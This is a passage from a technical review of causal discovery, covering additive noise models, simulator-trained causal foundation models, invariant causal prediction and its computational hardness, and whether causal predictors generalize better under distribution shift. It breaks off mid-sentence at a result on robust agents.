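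They compared both algorithms with five others on three kinds of simulated data, using 500 observations and 100 repetitions. In the first, Y has one cause and three effects. In the second, Y has three correlated causes and no effects. In the third, each of three variables is randomly chosen to be a cause or an effect of Y, and Y follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long upper tail. Each cell below gives the percentage of true causes found, then the percentage of runs with no false cause.

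| Method | One cause, three effects | Three causes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISD | 98 / 100 | 82 / 100 | 72 / 100 |
| Score | 100 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 92 / 88 |
| RESIT | 52 / 18 | 36 / 100 | 2 / 94 |
| CAM-UV | 96 / 40 | 2 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Pairwise slope | 100 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 22 |

In the second test every candidate is a cause, so a false selection is impossible. The pairwise slope method finds every cause in all three tests mainly because it labels almost every candidate a cause. The comparison favours the new algorithms, which received the correct class F each time. RESIT assumes additive noise for every variable, and the first and third kinds of data break that assumption.

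In a further simulation, ISD found few causes when the interaction between two causes was weak and more as it grew stronger, as the theorem predicts.

Bodik and Chavez-Demoulin also studied fertility rates in more than 200 countries, with GDP, education spending, infant mortality and continent as candidate causes. When they assumed additive noise, their tests rejected every subset of the candidates because the spread of the data varied too much. With location-scale models, four subsets passed, and infant mortality was the only variable in all four. It was also the only common variable when they assumed that fertility is normally distributed given its causes. An earlier study that used several environments had reached the same conclusion. But religious beliefs or politics could affect both fertility and the candidates, and the researchers acknowledge that their assumption about hidden causes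 is open to question.

### Unmeasured intermediate variables

Removing an intermediate variable from a nonparametric structural equation model leaves another nonparametric structural equation model. If X affects Z and Z affects Y, we can substitute the equation for Z into the equation for Y and merge the two noise variables. Linear models also remain linear after this substitution, but nonlinear additive noise models usually do not keep their additive noise form.

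Cai, Qiao and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery with Cascade Nonlinear Additive Noise Models*, give the chain

X2 = 2·tanh(5·X1) + N2,  X3 = (X2/2)³ + N3,

where X1, N2 and N3 are independent and uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Each step is an additive noise model. Now suppose that nobody measured X2. When X1 is 0, X2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and cubing makes its contribution to X3 almost constant, so X3 varies over a range of about 1.03. When X1 is 0.5, X2 lies between about 1.5 and 2.5. The cube stretches those differences, and X3 varies over a range of about 2.5. The spread of X3 depends on X1, so the residual test rejects the correct direction.

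The problem is hard to avoid because most causes act through unmeasured variables. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest treating additive noise models as approximations. The post-nonlinear class has the same weakness. Cai and colleagues propose a larger class, in which the cause acts through a chain of unmeasured variables and noise is added at each step. They use a neural network to estimate the hidden noise and compare how well the two causal directions explain the data. They argue that the direction is still identifiable in most cases, though not when the functions are linear and the noise is normal.

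*Discovery of Causal Additive Models in the Presence of Unobserved Variables* (Maeda and Shimizu, 2021) proves that when a nonlinear additive model has hidden common causes or hidden intermediate variables, regression and independence tests cannot identify all the causal relations among the measured variables. The paper's method, listed as CAM-UV in the table above, aims to find only the relations that remain identifiable.

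### What additive noise implies about individuals

Additive noise also determines what would have happened to each person under a different treatment, which experiments leave open. It does so through rank preservation, because each person keeps the same noise, and therefore the same rank, at every value of the cause, as in the first of De Lara's dose models.

Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, prove more generally that if all variables are measured and every equation has additive noise, the graph and the distribution together determine each individual's counterfactual outcome. One can assume additive noise to find the graph without believing what it implies about individuals. Peters and colleagues take this position and do not claim to predict counterfactuals.

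### When the restriction is false

In *Identifiability of Causal Graphs using Functional Models*, Peters and colleagues describe how a restriction can fail. If several graphs fit, the learner should give no answer. If none fits, as in the fertility data with additive noise, the learner should try another model class. The danger is that a wrong graph fits when the true process lies outside the class.

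The uniform example shows how this could happen. Suppose that Y is the cause, that it has the triangular distribution of a sum of two uniform variables, and that X1 = Y/2 + (1 − |Y|/2)·M. The data have the same distribution as before, so the residual test again indicates that X1 causes Y, which is now wrong. More data would only strengthen the apparent evidence for the wrong direction.

Peters and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, drawing on an argument by Janzing and Steudel. The distribution of the cause and the mechanism would have to match precisely for a simple equation to appear in the wrong direction. In the example, the noise has to shrink at exactly the rate that matches the distribution of Y. This is a good argument against an exact fit, but practical algorithms do not always require one. RESIT always returns a graph, and chooses the variable whose residual is least dependent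 even when every residual is dependent. If an unmeasured intermediate variable makes the residual in the true direction dependent, RESIT can choose the wrong direction because the residual there is less dependent.

### Models trained on simulated equations

A modeller can also restrict the functions without writing down a class, by choosing the data used to train a neural network. Hollmann and colleagues introduced TabPFN in 2023, beginning a line of such models that predict one column of a table from the others. To generate many varied tables, its developers used random structural equations. They then trained the network to fill in hidden target values. Given a new table, the network returns predictions without further training. Because it learns to predict the target, it uses both the target's causes and its effects.

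Later models keep this design but train the network to answer causal questions. Han and colleagues trained CAFE to predict what one individual's outcome would have been under another treatment. The training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random graph without loops, and choose one variable as the treatment and another as the outcome.
2. Give each variable with direct causes an equation that adds noise to the output of a small neural network with random weights.
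3. Generate a table of individuals from these equations.
4. For some further individuals, generate their actual data, then set the treatment to a new value, keep all other noise values and work through the equations again. This gives the true counterfactual outcome.
5. Give CAFE the table, one individual's actual data and the new treatment value. CAFE returns a probability for each of 5,000 ranges of the outcome.
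6. Adjust CAFE's weights to raise the probability of the range that contains the true answer.

The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A network that minimised it perfectly would return a Bayesian average over all the systems in the simulator, weighting each system by how well it explains the data and how often the simulator produces that system. The simulator therefore serves as the class F. Qiao and colleagues make the same point about their own network for finding graphs, which is meant to learn across many assumptions rather than remove them.

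Noise in CAFE's simulator is either absent or additive, with a normal, Laplace, Gumbel, uniform or exponential distribution. Variables without direct causes follow normal, uniform or Zipf distributions, and the simulator hides no variables. As a result, rank preservation holds in every answer.

Restricting the functions also leaves some uncertainty that data cannot remove. For example, a unit in the linear normal pair X1 and Y might have X1 = 1 and Y = 1.5. Setting X1 to 3 would have given Y = 3.5 if X1 is the cause, but would have left Y at 1.5 if Y is the cause. Both directions fit the data equally well, so the ideal answer assigns some probability to each outcome, in proportions that depend on the simulator.

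Han and colleagues tested CAFE on seven simulated data sets with additive noise, and it had the lowest average error on six. On one with many background variables, its error was 0.15, compared with 0.42 for the best of the other methods and 0.74 for assuming that the treatment changes nothing. CAFE did much worse on two data sets built around Simpson's paradox, in which confounding can reverse an association. Its errors were 0.93 and 1.20, compared with 1.36 and 1.37 for assuming no change.

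Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, train their model, TabPFN-CFM, on data from a broader simulator. This simulator also draws its functions from random neural networks, but it varies the noise distributions and leaves some variables out of the table, so some common causes are hidden. The model learns to predict ordinary outcomes, outcomes under intervention, counterfactuals and the graph itself. In half of the training cases, it also receives the true graph.

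To test TabPFN-CFM on unfamiliar functions, Zhu and colleagues replaced the random neural networks in the simulator with random combinations of waves. Given tables of 1,024 rows, TabPFN-CFM scored a randomly chosen true arrow higher than a randomly chosen absent one about 89% of the time. The PC algorithm, which relies on independence tests, did so about 69% of the time. The next table shows the squared errors in predicting outcomes under intervention when no method received the graph.

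| Data | TabPFN-CFM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, unfamiliar functions | 0.765 | 0.885 |
| Amazon sales | 0.455 | 0.593 |
| Law school admissions | 0.904 | 0.900 |

The last two rows use real data sets, but the correct answers for the interventions come from software that applies an accepted causal graph, not from experiments, so these rows do not test whether the graph is right.

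An explicit class has a practical advantage over a simulator because its failure to fit the data can be visible. The additive noise model failed visibly on the fertility data, and the researchers moved to another class. A trained network returns an answer for any table it can read, even one unlike anything in its training. Given the uniform data above, a network that had learned CAFE's simulator perfectly would assign probability 1 to X1 causing Y, even if the true equation ran from Y to X1 with shrinking noise. Adding location-scale equations to the simulator would lower that probability, because both directions would then be possible.

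## What do data from several settings add?

With unrestricted functions and data from one setting, a learner cannot tell whether X1 in the running example is a cause or an effect of Y. Data from a second setting, where X1 behaves differently, can settle this even if the functions remain unrestricted. Researchers call such settings environments. They can be hospitals, years, continents or the two arms of an experiment. The learner does not need to know which equations differ between them.

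### Why the target's distribution given its causes stays the same

Suppose that Y = fY(PAY, NY) in every environment, with the same function and the same noise distribution, and that NY is independent of the direct causes. Among units whose direct causes have the values x, Y equals fY(x, NY), so

P(Y ≤ y | PAY = x, environment e) = P(fY(x, NY) ≤ y).

The right-hand side does not contain e, so the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every environment where the values x occur. The distributions of the causes, the equations for the effects and the arrows among the other variables may change.

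This property, called invariance, relies on autonomy. It also requires that nobody intervenes on Y and that Y shares no hidden cause with its direct causes. It does not require faithfulness or any particular functional form, and the noise variables of the other equations can depend on one another.

Other sets of variables can be invariant too. If the distribution of Y given XS is the same in every environment, the functional representation lemma gives an equation Y = g(XS, U), where the noise U is independent of XS and both g and the distribution of U are the same in every environment. A learner therefore cannot conclude from invariance alone that the variables in S cause Y.

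### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, deal with this by looking for what all the invariant sets have in common:

1. For every subset of the candidate predictors, including the empty set, test whether Y given that subset has the same distribution in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
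3. Return the variables that appear in every one of them.

Let S* be the set of direct causes, and let α be the error rate of each test, such as 5%. If the test accepts S*, the output cannot contain anything outside S*, because it contains only variables that all the accepted subsets share. The test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α, so

P(output ⊆ S*) ≥ P(S* accepted) ≥ 1 − α.

With 20 candidates there are more than a million subsets to test, but the learner does not have to correct for the number of tests. This is because a false cause can enter the output only if the learner wrongly rejects S*. Wrongly accepting another subset can only make the output smaller.

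The running example shows which kind of change is informative. Suppose that in the second environment, either the equation for X2 becomes X2 = 2·Y + X3 + N2, or the variance of X1 rises from 1 to 4. The table gives the error variance of the best prediction of Y from each subset. In this example, whenever that variance is the same as in the original environment, the whole distribution of Y given the subset is also the same.

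| Predictors | Original | X2's equation changed | X1's variance changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.43 |
| X3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| X1 and X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 and X3 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| X1, X2 and X3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

When X2's equation changes, the invariant subsets are the empty set, {X1}, {X3} and {X1, X3}. No variable is in all four, so the output is empty. The learner can still rule out X2 as a direct cause, since no invariant subset contains it. When X1's variance changes, the invariant subsets are the four that contain X1, and the output is {X1}.

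The output is empty whenever Y has the same distribution in every environment, so a change between environments is useful only if it affects Y's distribution through Y's causes. With unlimited data, further environments can only eliminate subsets, so they may add variables to the output but never remove any.

For linear equations with normal noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method finds all the direct causes if, for each variable other than Y, some environment sets that variable alone to a value different from its usual mean. Changing just one direct cause, B, is enough to find them all if all the others have arrows into B, except for special values of the coefficients. A regression that leaves out another cause, A, attributes part of A's effect to B. The intervention changes how A and B are related, which changes the size of that part.

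The condition about the mean matters. Let Y = A + B + NY and B = −A + NB, where A and NB have the same distribution with mean 0. Without intervention, Y = NB + NY. Setting A to 0 also gives Y = NB + NY, and setting B to 0 gives Y = A + NY. Y has the same distribution in all three settings, so the learner identifies neither cause despite having an intervention on each.

### Yeast genes and college degrees

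Peters and colleagues applied the linear version to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment consisted of 160 ordinary samples, and the other of samples from strains that each lacked one gene. To test a predicted cause, they held back the strain without that gene and checked whether the target gene's activity in that strain fell in the top or bottom 1% of its usual range.

The method made eight predictions that the researchers could check, and six were right. Random guesses would have been right about 9% of the time, and none of the other methods had more than two correct predictions among its top eight. Eight is a small number, though. When the researchers accepted models that fitted less well, 9 of 21 predictions were right. Indirect effects also counted as correct.

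A learner can also create environments without experiments, by splitting one data set on a variable that Y does not affect and that affects Y, if at all, only through the candidate causes. Peters and colleagues split 4,739 American pupils by whether they lived more than 10 miles from a four-year college, and looked for causes of getting a bachelor's degree. Their test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 subsets of candidate causes. When they combined the 90% confidence intervals for each variable's effect over all the accepted subsets, only the intervals for the pupil's test score and for whether the father lacked a degree excluded zero. The analysis assumes that distance has no direct effect on getting a degree, which is doubtful because living near a college makes it cheaper to attend.

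### The nonlinear version

If the true equations are nonlinear, a linear test can lead to a false cause. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, give the example

Y = X1 + 0.5·X1² + NY,  X2 = 0.5·X1² − X1 + Y + N2,

where the two noise variables are normal with equal variance, and the environments differ only in X1. The equation for Y suggests the guess X1 + 0.5·X1², and the equation for X2 suggests X2 − 0.5·X1² + X1. The best guess is their average, X1 + 0.5·X2, because the squares cancel. A linear regression on X1 and X2 is therefore invariant, while a linear regression on X1 alone is not. The linear method returns both variables, although X2 is an effect of Y. A test that allows curves would also accept {X1}, and the output would be X1.

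The nonlinear version tests whether Y is independent of the environment given each subset. No test of this kind works well for every distribution, so Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six approaches.

| Test | What the learner checks |
|---|---|
| Kernel | A general measure of dependence between Y and the environment, given the subset |
| Residual prediction | Whether the subset and the environment help to predict the errors of a flexible regression |
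| Environment prediction | Whether knowing Y helps to guess the environment |
| Target prediction | Whether knowing the environment helps to predict Y |
| Residual distribution | Whether the errors of one pooled regression have the same distribution everywhere |
| Quantile prediction | Whether Y exceeds its predicted quantiles equally often everywhere |

Target prediction misses a change that affects only the spread of Y, and the residual distribution test can miss a reversed effect. For example, if Y = X + N in one environment and Y = −X + N in another of equal size, with X symmetric around zero, the pooled regression line is flat and its residuals have the same distribution in both environments.

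In a demonstration on a chain of three variables, the researchers ran fifteen versions of these tests on the same data to find the one cause of the middle variable. Seven versions found it and eight returned nothing. Four of those eight rejected every subset, and the other four accepted subsets with no variable in common.

The main comparison used 27,478 simulations of a graph with six variables. Each simulation had one environment without interventions and two with them, and between 100 and 5,000 observations. The functions were linear, flat below zero, square-root or sinusoidal, and the effects of several causes could add or multiply. For all six approaches, the share of runs that returned a false cause was close to or below the intended 5%.

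The methods often missed true causes. Heinze-Deml and colleagues scored each output by dividing the number of variables in both the output and the true set by the number in at least one of them, so a perfect answer scores 1. The average was around 0.4, but this includes two of the six possible targets that had no causes, for which an empty output scored 1. The best methods scored about 0.33 for one target with a single cause and only about 0.1 for the target with three causes.

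When Y has several causes, finding them all is hard because each has to vary between environments in a way that affects Y. In the earlier example Y = X1 + X4 + N, if only X1 changes, the test accepts {X1} and the output omits X4. For one target, the methods also did worse with 5,000 observations than with 2,000, because the larger sample made small errors in the fitted curves detectable, and the tests then rejected the true set.

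Heinze-Deml and colleagues also studied fertility rates, using continents as environments and nine candidate causes. One of their tests accepted three subsets:

- mortality under age five;
- infant mortality, imports and urban population;
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per person.

No variable appears in all three accepted subsets, so the output is empty. But each subset contains one of the two measures of child mortality, which are so highly correlated that either can replace the other. If S* is among the accepted subsets, at least one of the two measures is a direct cause. The researchers call such a minimal group a "defining set", and the claim that it contains a direct cause has the same error rate α as the original guarantee.

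The accepted models all predicted that fertility would fall in most African countries if both measures of child mortality fell to European levels. Their predictions differed when only one of the two changed. These predictions assume that the continent affects fertility only through the nine candidates, which would be false if, for example, attitudes to family size differ between continents for reasons unrelated to those nine.

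### Hidden causes and changes to the target

Hidden causes that affect only Y are harmless if their distribution stays the same, because they are part of Y's noise. A hidden cause that Y shares with one of its direct causes can make S* fail the test. Suppose A raises B, B affects Y, and a hidden U raises both B and Y. The environments differ in the distribution of A. Among units with the same B, those with a higher A tend to have a lower U, so the distribution of Y given B changes between environments. The invariant subsets are {A} and {A, B}, so the output is A, an indirect cause of Y.

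Peters and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and faithfulness, no worse kind of error than this can occur. Every variable in the output is then at least an indirect cause, whatever the hidden variables are.

Without faithfulness, the output can be entirely wrong. In the earlier example with X1 = X3 + U and Y = U + NY, neither feature affects Y. If the environments differ in X3, the distribution of Y stays the same and the output is correctly empty. If they differ in U, then because X1 − X3 equals U exactly, the only invariant subset is {X1, X3}, and the method returns both features. With a little noise in X1, no subset would be invariant, but the learner might need a lot of data to detect this.

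If Y is linear in its direct causes and the environments do not affect the hidden causes, a weaker test restores the guarantee. The learner looks for coefficients that give the remainder, Y minus the weighted sum of the predictors, the same distribution in every environment. The remainder no longer has to be independent of the predictors. The test also allows feedback between Y and the predictors. But ordinary regression does not find these coefficients, and the time needed to search a grid of values grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

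An intervention on Y makes S* fail the invariance test. Under faithfulness every other subset fails too, so the output is empty. An uninformative change also gives an empty output, but the test results distinguish the two cases. If the tests reject every subset, an assumption is probably false. If they accept the empty set, the learner has no evidence that the distribution of Y changed. When at most two of ten environments involve an intervention on Y, the learner can still accept any subset that is invariant across at least eight of them.

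### How hard is the search?

The number of subsets doubles with every additional candidate. A learner can stop as soon as the test accepts the empty set or two subsets with no common member, because the output must then be empty. Otherwise, the learner can limit the size of the subsets or discard weak predictors before testing. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues preselected ten candidates for each gene and considered at most three at a time, which leaves 176 subsets. Any true cause discarded during preselection acts as a hidden variable.

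Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that no algorithm for finding invariant subsets is both fast and correct in every case, unless P = NP. They consider linear regressions in two environments and a learner who knows every variance and covariance exactly. The learner only has to decide whether any subset of the predictors has the same regression coefficients, not all zero, in both environments. This problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

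The proof translates 3SAT, a logic puzzle, into a pair of environments. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "v1 is true or v2 is false or v5 is false". Each clause has three parts, so there are seven ways to satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create one predictor for each way, plus one extra predictor for the whole puzzle. In the first environment, the predictors are uncorrelated and every regression coefficient is 1. They choose the covariances in the second environment so that the coefficients are again all 1 only for a subset that contains the extra predictor and one predictor from each clause, with no variable both true and false, so finding an invariant subset is equivalent to solving the puzzle.

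The problem stays hard when there is at most one such subset, when the learner needs only approximately correct coefficients, and when the whole distribution has to be invariant. By comparison, finding the best linear predictor of Y only requires solving a system of linear equations. But the theorem is about the worst case, and real data may be easier.

Extra assumptions can make the problem easier. Gu and colleagues show that if the direct causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, a learner can examine the predictors one at a time. Their method is a regression that penalises each predictor whose individual relation to Y varies between environments. In the running example, a large enough penalty removes X2 after either of the two changes and leaves only X1.

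### A neural method for unrestricted functions

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, search for the most predictive invariant set instead of the intersection. They train one neural network, g, to predict Y from some subset S of the variables. For each environment, another network, f, looks for patterns in g's errors, using only the variables in S. The loss is g's squared error plus a multiple γ of

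max over f of E[(Y − g)·f − f²/2], added up over the environments.

The best f is the difference between g and the true mean of Y given S in that environment. The maximum is then half the average square of this difference, so the penalty is zero only if g equals that mean in every environment. With a large enough γ, the method selects the invariant predictor with the smallest squared error.

This requires only the mean of Y to be invariant, so the spread of the noise may differ between environments. However, more wrong sets also satisfy this weaker requirement. In the hardness paper, Gu and colleagues give the example of a chain X1 → Y → X2 in which Y and the noise in X2 both have variance 1. The coefficient of Y in the equation for X2 is 1/2 in one environment and 2 in the other. The regression of Y on X2 has slope 0.4 in both, so X2 passes a test of means, but a test of the whole distribution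 would reject it because the error variance falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

To avoid trying every subset, the neural method gives each variable a random gate between 0 and 1 and gradually pushes the gates towards fully open or fully closed. Gradient descent can then train the gates together with the networks. Gu and colleagues prove that, if the environments differ enough, the network that minimises the loss learns roughly as efficiently as one given the right variables from the start. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find this network.

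The two ways of choosing among invariant sets make opposite errors. With unlimited data, they give these answers in the running example:

| What differs from the original setting | Variables in every invariant set | Most predictive invariant set |
|---|---|---|
| X2's equation | None | X1 |
| X1's variance | X1 | X1, X2 and X3 |
| X2's equation in one environment, X1's variance in another | X1 | X1 |

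The intersection can miss direct causes. The most predictive invariant set contains all of them, but it can also contain an effect such as X2 if no environment changes how that effect arises. Gu and colleagues call the members of this set "pragmatic direct causes". These match the actual direct causes only when the interventions are varied enough.

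## Do direct causes predict better when conditions change?

The relation between Y and a set of predictors that includes an effect of Y can be invariant in every setting the learner has seen and still change in the next one. Direct causes seem safer because their relation to Y comes from Y's own equation. A theorem supports this intuition, but only for the worst case and under assumptions beyond those of a nonparametric structural equation model.

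### The worst-case argument

Let m(x) be the mean of Y when its direct causes have the values x. If every equation except the one for Y can change in any way, no predictor has a smaller worst-case squared error than m.

The argument compares each setting with a twin, in which an experimenter draws the direct causes from the same distribution but draws every other feature independently of everything else. The error of m is the same in both settings, because it depends only on Y and the direct causes. The other features carry no information about Y in the twin, so no predictor beats m there. Every other predictor therefore has at least as large an error in the twin as m has in the original setting.

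| What the argument needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Y's equation and noise distribution stay the same | Autonomy, plus the assumption that nobody changes Y's own equation |
| Y's noise is independent of its direct causes | Independent noise |
| The learner measures all the direct causes and knows which they are | An added assumption |
| The learner knows m at every value the causes will take | An added assumption |
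| The other equations can change in any way | An added assumption: the model allows such changes but does not predict them |
| The worst case is what matters | The learner's choice |

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to systems with hidden causes. Suppose Y = f(direct causes) + noise, where hidden variables may affect both the noise and the features. The error of f then equals the variance of the noise in every setting. If the possible settings include at least one in which the features are independent of the hidden variables, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than f. But ordinary regression does not find f here, because the noise and the direct causes are dependent in the training data.

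### How large does the change have to be?

In the running example, the best predictor from all three features, (X1 + X2 − X3)/2, has an error variance of 0.5, compared with 1 for X1 alone. Now suppose that somebody replaces X2 with an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 4. X2 had the same mean and variance before, so looking at X2 by itself would reveal nothing. The error of the full predictor becomes

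Y − (X1 + X2 − X3)/2 = X1/2 + NY + X3/2 − X2/2,

which has variance 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.5. Guessing 0 for every unit would give 2, and X1 alone still gives 1.

Milder changes favour the full predictor. Let the new equation be X2 = c·Y + X3 + N2, where c was 1 in the training data. The full predictor's error variance is then

[(1 − c)² + (2 − c)² + 1]/4.

This error variance equals 1 at c ≈ 0.38 and at c ≈ 2.62, and is smaller in between. Y's effect on X2 can therefore weaken by about three-fifths before X1 alone becomes the better predictor. A moderately stronger effect lowers the error variance, to 0.375 at c = 1.5. If only the distribution of X1 changes, the error variance stays at 0.5, as in the previous section.

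A learner who knows roughly how large the changes will be can choose something in between. Suppose that the new setting adds a constant s to X2, as a badly calibrated instrument would. Consider predictors of the form (1 − w)·X1 + w·(X2 − X3), where w = 0 uses only the cause and w = 1/2 is the full predictor. Their mean squared error is

(1 − w)² + w²·(1 + s²).

If s can lie anywhere between −S and S, the worst-case error is smallest at w = 1/(2 + S²). For S = 2, this gives w = 1/6.

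| Shift in X2 | X1 alone | Compromise for shifts up to 2 | Full predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.17 | 4.50 |

For any finite S, the best w is above zero, so the learner should give the effect X2 some weight. X1 alone becomes the best choice only when the shifts have no limit. Christiansen and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear predictors, where the changes must be unbounded in every direction. They also show that a predictor designed for a limited set of changes can do worse than the causal one when the actual changes go beyond that set, as in the last row of the table.

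### Outside the observed range

The worst-case argument assumes that the learner knows m at every value the causes will take. With unrestricted functions, the data can determine m only at values the causes have already taken. Suppose that in the training data X1 lies between −1 and 1 and Y = X1 + NY. The data are equally compatible with a function that follows this line up to X1 = 1 and then rises eleven times as fast. At X1 = 2, the mean of Y would then be 12 instead of 2, and a learner who extended the line would have a mean squared error of 101 instead of 1.

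Christiansen and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this if f can be any continuous function and the new settings reach a whole region outside the training range. For any predictor, there are systems that fit the training data exactly but make the predictor's worst-case error exceed the best possible worst-case error by arbitrarily large amounts. This holds even if the learner knows f perfectly within the training range.

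Restricting the function restores some of the guarantee. If the function is never steeper than K, two candidates that agree within the range can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ outside it. When the features are independent of the hidden variables in every new setting, the extra squared error is at most 4K²δ². With a maximum slope of 2, this bound is 16 at X1 = 2. If the function continues in a straight line beyond the range, the learner can extrapolate exactly. Data from inside the range cannot confirm either assumption. The full predictor has the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer it.

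### Sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the idea on 16 classification tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set had several domains, some for training and others for testing. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains were racial groups.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and medical advice. Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, they classed four as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. They classed another 13 as "arguably causal", including obesity and diet, which affect the risk of diabetes but can also change after a diagnosis. They classed six others, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, as probable effects.

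The main comparison included 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new ones, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, the models that used only causal features did little more than predict the more common answer.

Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly more with the causal features than with all features. Causal features had a clear advantage on this measure only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the majority answer. In all five tasks that included probable effects of the target, adding these effects to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain.

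Methods that search automatically for causes or invariant predictors did not help. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. They also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none predicted significantly better than the full set. The exceptions came from a task that involves predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, and all of them left out the skill that the question tests, which is one of the most obvious causes in the study.

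The causal models may have done worse partly because Nastl and Hardt chose the causal features so cautiously. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) used the same classification on eight data sets and reported average accuracies, in per cent, for untuned models. XGBoost, in the next table, combines many decision trees.

| Features | XGBoost, training domains | XGBoost, new domains | Neural network, new domains |
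|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2 | 69.9 | 69.7 |
| Causal and arguably causal | 84.8 | 76.7 | 73.8 |
| All | 85.2 | 77.0 | 73.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from adding the arguably causal features, many of which may be direct causes. Adding the remaining features improves XGBoost by 0.3 points and worsens the neural network by 0.5. These results are strong evidence against predicting from a short list of undisputed causes, but much weaker evidence about the complete set of direct causes, which nobody knows for these tasks.

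Leaving out a relevant feature is also usually a worse mistake than including a useless one. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) measured both mistakes in simulated tasks where conditions did not change. Omitting a member of the target's Markov blanket harmed prediction more than adding a redundant feature, for every prediction method they report. More data reduce the noise that a redundant feature adds to estimation, but they cannot replace the information in a missing feature.

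### Which premises failed?

Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem but doubt that its premises hold in data like theirs. Their critics largely share this doubt but draw a different conclusion from it. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full predictors. Many features classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains, while many of the other features had stable relations to it. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that features were misclassified or hidden causes were at work, so Nastl and Hardt's study did not test the theory under its own assumptions.

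They also simulate a case in which the causal predictor does better, using the equation y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise, where x is the causal feature and r is the non-causal ones. They set s to 1 in training and −1 in testing. Read as a structural equation, this makes r a direct cause of y, and changing s changes the target's own equation. The running example gives a cleaner reversal. With c = −1 in the equation for X2, the full predictor has an error variance of 3.5, while the predictor that uses only X1 stays at 1.

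Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden causes whose distribution differs between domains. Suppose that Y = X + U + NY, where U is hidden, and that P = U + M is a measured proxy for U. All the variables on the right-hand sides are independent with variance 1 and, in training, mean 0. X is the only measured direct cause of Y. Predicting Y with X alone gives a mean squared error of 2, while X + P/2 gives 1.5. If the mean of U then rises to 2, the errors become 6 and 2.5. P does not cause Y, but including it improves the prediction more after the change because P depends on U, whose mean has shifted.

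The explanation is plausible, but Reddy and colleagues' evidence for it is less convincing. They estimate how much information the domain gives about the target once the features are known. For seven of the eight data sets the estimate is about 2, although the maximum for a yes-or-no target is 1 bit. Even a correct estimate could not distinguish hidden causes from a change in the target's own equation, such as the differences they mention between American states' eligibility rules for food stamps.

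The changes may also have been too mild. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, point out that on most popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in the new ones. They argue that such a benchmark cannot show whether avoiding unstable correlations is useful, because it does not contain the changes that make those correlations harmful. In the running example, the full predictor does better whenever c is between 0.38 and 2.62, so a test within that range would never favour X1.

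Averages can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which the models with higher training-domain accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Because the method looks for such groups, it can show that they exist but not how often a user would meet a new setting made up of them.

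These criticisms explain why causal predictors did worse, but they do not identify a real task where such predictors do better. Nastl and Hardt suggest looking at predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and at predicting hospital deaths after a change in the record-keeping system. In a later medical test, *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) also found that its model did better on data from new settings with all variables than with only the estimated direct causes. For a learner who expects ordinary differences between states, hospitals or years, the evidence so far favours using all the features. The case for direct causes is stronger when someone may deliberately change an effect of the target, or when one very bad failure would matter more than average accuracy.

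### What a learner needs in order to adapt

All these comparisons use a predictor that stays the same after the change. A learner who knows what has changed can adjust. In the running example, it would use all three features until somebody replaced X2, and then switch to X1. To do this, the learner must know how X2 normally arises, as well as what causes Y.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a general result of this kind. An agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff, called its utility. The theorem assumes that

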